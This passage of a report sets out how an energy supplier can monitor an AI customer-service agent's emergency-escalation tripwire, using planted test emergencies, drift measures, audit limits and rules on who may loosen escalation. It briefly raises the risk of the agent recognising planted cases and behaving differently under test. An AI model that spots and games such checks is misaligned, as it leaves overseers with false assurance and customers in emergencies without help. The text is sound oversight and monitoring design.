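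Among NHS 111 callers who later died or needed organ support, those with three or more contacts had about four times the odds of having first received a non-urgent answer (confidence interval 1.7 to 9.7). This may be partly because a wrong answer gives people a reason to ring back, but the pattern was similar when Marincowitz and colleagues used the last call before the patient deteriorated instead of the first. The supplier should therefore review cases in which a customer writes again soon after the agent has closed their earlier case.

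A team should also be careful about muting repeat alerts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, simulated an eight-hour mute after each Epic alert. The model's score fell from 0.62 to 0.53 on the 0.5-to-1 scale, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that came closer to the onset of sepsis.

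### Why fewer cancers per referral can be good news

English family doctors made 3.2 million urgent referrals for suspected cancer in 2024–25, nearly double the number ten years earlier, according to the UK government's *Technical annex to the 2026 National Cancer Plan* (2026). Over a longer period, the share of referrals that proved to be cancer fell by almost half. Figures from NHS England show what happened for all cancers and for lung cancer:

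| Year ending March | All cancers, 2010 | All cancers, 2023 | Lung, 2010 | Lung, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent referrals per 100,000 people | 1,730 | 5,071 | 85 | 145 |
| Share that proved to be cancer | 10.8% | 6.0% | 26.4% | 12.7% |
| Cancers found per 100,000 people | 187 | 304 | 22 | 18 |
| Share of treated cancers that came through urgent referral | 42.3% | 55.6% | 36.4% | 28.0% |

For all cancers together, referrals rose by 3,341 per 100,000 people, and cancers found through referral rose by 117. About 3.5% of the extra referrals were cancer, just above the 3% risk at which NICE generally recommends referral. An ageing population accounts for some of the extra cancers, so the true yield was probably lower. But as the yield fell, doctors caught a larger share of cancers through referral, and that share is the closest measure of sensitivity in these figures.

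For lung cancer, doctors referred 70% more people and found fewer cancers. This may be partly because screening now finds some lung cancers first. The overall figures don't show this difference at all, and the supplier could make the same mistake by combining its figures for gas reports, medical equipment and suicide.

### Why the handoff count hides a failure

Suppose an update reduces the sensitivity of the supplier's tripwire from 90% to 60% and leaves its specificity alone:

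| One week | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies caught | 45 | 30 |
| Emergencies missed | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 498 | 498 |
| Total handoffs | 543 | 528 |
| Misses expected in a random check of 500 closed cases | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Caught out of 100 planted emergencies | 90 | 60 |

Missed emergencies quadruple, but handoffs fall by only 3%. Chance alone would move the weekly total of handoffs between about 497 and 589, and the weather or a price rise could widen that range.

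A random check of closed cases isn't much better. It would find no misses in about a third of weeks after the failure, and at least one miss in nearly a quarter of weeks before it.

The number of necessary handoffs is more informative. It falls from 45 to 30, a drop that chance would rarely produce. But a week with only 33 emergencies would also produce 30 necessary handoffs at the old sensitivity, so the supplier could not tell whether the tripwire was failing or the week was quiet.

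Planted cases avoid this problem because the supplier knows how many emergencies it put in. If it plants 100 each week and investigates whenever the tripwire catches fewer than 82, a tripwire that still catches 90% would trigger a needless investigation about once every four years. A drop to 60% would almost certainly trigger an investigation in the first week. Smaller drops would take longer to detect. A drop to 80% would trigger an investigation in about 64% of weeks, and a drop to 85% in only 16%.

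### The limits of planted cases

Planted cases contain only dangers that their writers thought of. They show changes in the tripwire but not in what customers say. If people start describing a gas leak in a new way, the tripwire can keep catching 90 planted cases a week while missing most of the real ones.

The supplier can reduce this problem by keeping half of the planted cases fixed and rewriting the other half each month from recent emergencies, including missed ones. *RADE* (2026) recommends a similar pair of test sets for every update. A drop on the fixed half means the agent has changed. If the score drops only on the rewritten half, customers' wording has probably changed. The team that adjusts the tripwire should not see either half.

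Planted cases can also harm the service. The tripwire would catch 90 of them a week, twice the number of real emergencies, and an adviser who kept getting invented gas leaks might hesitate over a real one. Software should therefore record most planted handoffs and remove them before they join the queue. A few can go through to test whether advisers respond, as long as advisers know such tests happen and the system reveals each one before anyone sends an engineer.

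The agent should not be able to recognise planted cases. If they all come from accounts opened on the same day, the results may be a poor guide to how it treats customers.

### When the model changes

The supplier might not control when its model changes. *AI Assurance* (2026) reports that providers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release and do not always announce changes to the models they host. It recommends treating a move to a new model as a full release and rechecking every step that uses a model. For the supplier, those steps include listing cues and any second look at the handoffs.

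In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), researchers gave the same coding tasks to different versions of Claude and found several changes in behaviour. One database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 but failed one the next day, and the researchers took this as a sign that the provider had made an unannounced change. But model output varies from run to run, so a single failure is weak evidence. With a hundred planted cases, the supplier could judge much more reliably whether something had changed.

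*RADE* also proposes a simple measure of drift between versions, the share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes:

*D* = number of cases with a different outcome / number of cases.

This measure would barely reflect the failure described above if it were calculated over an ordinary week's cases. If the update changed nothing except the 15 additional misses, *D* would be 15 in 10,000, or 0.15%. The supplier should also calculate *D* separately for known emergencies, where the same failure gives 30%.

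On emergencies, *D* can also reveal changes that don't show up in sensitivity. Suppose the old and new versions each miss 30 of 300 test emergencies, but only 10 of these are missed by both. Sensitivity is 90% for both versions, while *D* is 40/300, or 13%. Twenty kinds of message that used to reach an adviser no longer do, and someone should read them before the release.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) recommends suspending an agent as soon as its provider releases a new model version, until the agent passes its checks again, with no exceptions for the two highest-risk classes. For the supplier, a week's suspension would send 10,000 cases to staff, at a cost of £50,000. It would cost less to keep the old version running while the new one goes through the four release steps, but the supplier can do this only if it starts well before the old version's retirement date. If the provider changes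 the model without warning and the agent fails the planted cases, the supplier should suspend it.

### A monitoring plan

Even in medicine, plans for monitoring AI after release are rare. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had one. *SMART*, a template for documenting clinical AI, includes an example with useful fixed limits. Staff review the model every quarter and revalidate it if the base rate shifts by more than 10% or if its score, on a scale from 0.5 to 1, drops below 0.72.

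A quarter is too long for the supplier, which would miss about 195 more emergencies in 13 weeks if sensitivity fell to 60%. Its plan might look like this:

| What to watch each week | Normal | Limit | What to do at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total handoffs | About 543 | Below 470 or above 615 | Look for a fault or a change in the cases |
| Necessary handoffs | About 45 | Below 25 or above 65 | Compare with the planted cases |
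| Planted cases caught, out of 100 | About 90 | Below 82 | Return the affected kinds of case to staff and retest |
| Misses found in an audit of 500 closed cases | About 2 | 6 or more | Read the misses, and return similar cases to staff |
| Emergencies that advisers deal with properly | 80% of those they receive | Below 70% for two weeks | Check staffing, false alarms and the handoff summary |

The audit finds more misses than a random check because it concentrates on cases that came close to setting off the tripwire. If reviewers use the oversensitive filter described earlier and read 450 flagged cases and 50 others, they will find about two misses in a normal week and about eight after the fall to 60%. The limit of six misses would then catch the failure in roughly three weeks out of four. The flagged cases should include customers who wrote in again.

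Judging handoffs by what the messages showed at the time also avoids counting prevented harm as a false alarm. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) point out in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that clinicians who act on a prediction may prevent the outcome that would have proved it right. Similarly, if an adviser keeps a ventilator running, a reviewer who looked only at what happened to the customer would record a false alarm, so the tripwire would appear less accurate as advisers got better at preventing harm.

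The limits should apply to each kind of emergency as well as to the total, though the supplier would have to combine several weeks of cases to have enough of each kind. Each exception to a rule should have an owner and an expiry date, so it lapses unless somebody justifies it again.

### Who may loosen a tripwire

Any adviser or engineer should be able to tighten a tripwire at once, because a mistake will probably cause only a few days of extra handoffs. Loosening one can leave a customer without help, and nobody may notice for weeks. The decision to loosen a tripwire should belong to a named person who is responsible for customers' safety and whose budget does not benefit from fewer handoffs. Neither the agent nor the company that sells it should have a say.

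Whoever decides on a change needs to see the handoffs it would remove. At the supplier's average prices, removing them saves money if fewer than one in 100 was necessary. To be confident of that, reviewers would have to read 300 of them and find no emergencies, by the 3/*n* rule. If they found one, they would have to read about 475 in total.

The fixed rules need far more evidence before they are relaxed. If a missed gas leak costs £50,000 on average, the limit is one necessary handoff in 10,000, and reviewers would have to read 30,000 alarms in a row without finding a real leak. At the gas rule's rate of 20 false alarms a week, that would take about 29 years, so a few months without a real leak are no reason to relax it. The supplier can replace it with a more precise rule, but only after running both on the same cases and showing that the new one catches the same leaks.

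After an escalation rule is loosened, the old rule should keep running silently for a couple of months, as Epic's first model did at the four hospitals that moved to the second model. Staff can then read every case that the old rule would have escalated and the new one did not. The supplier should also record the date of each change, since researchers could measure the effect of Quebec's recoding of its dispatch priorities only because they knew when it happened.
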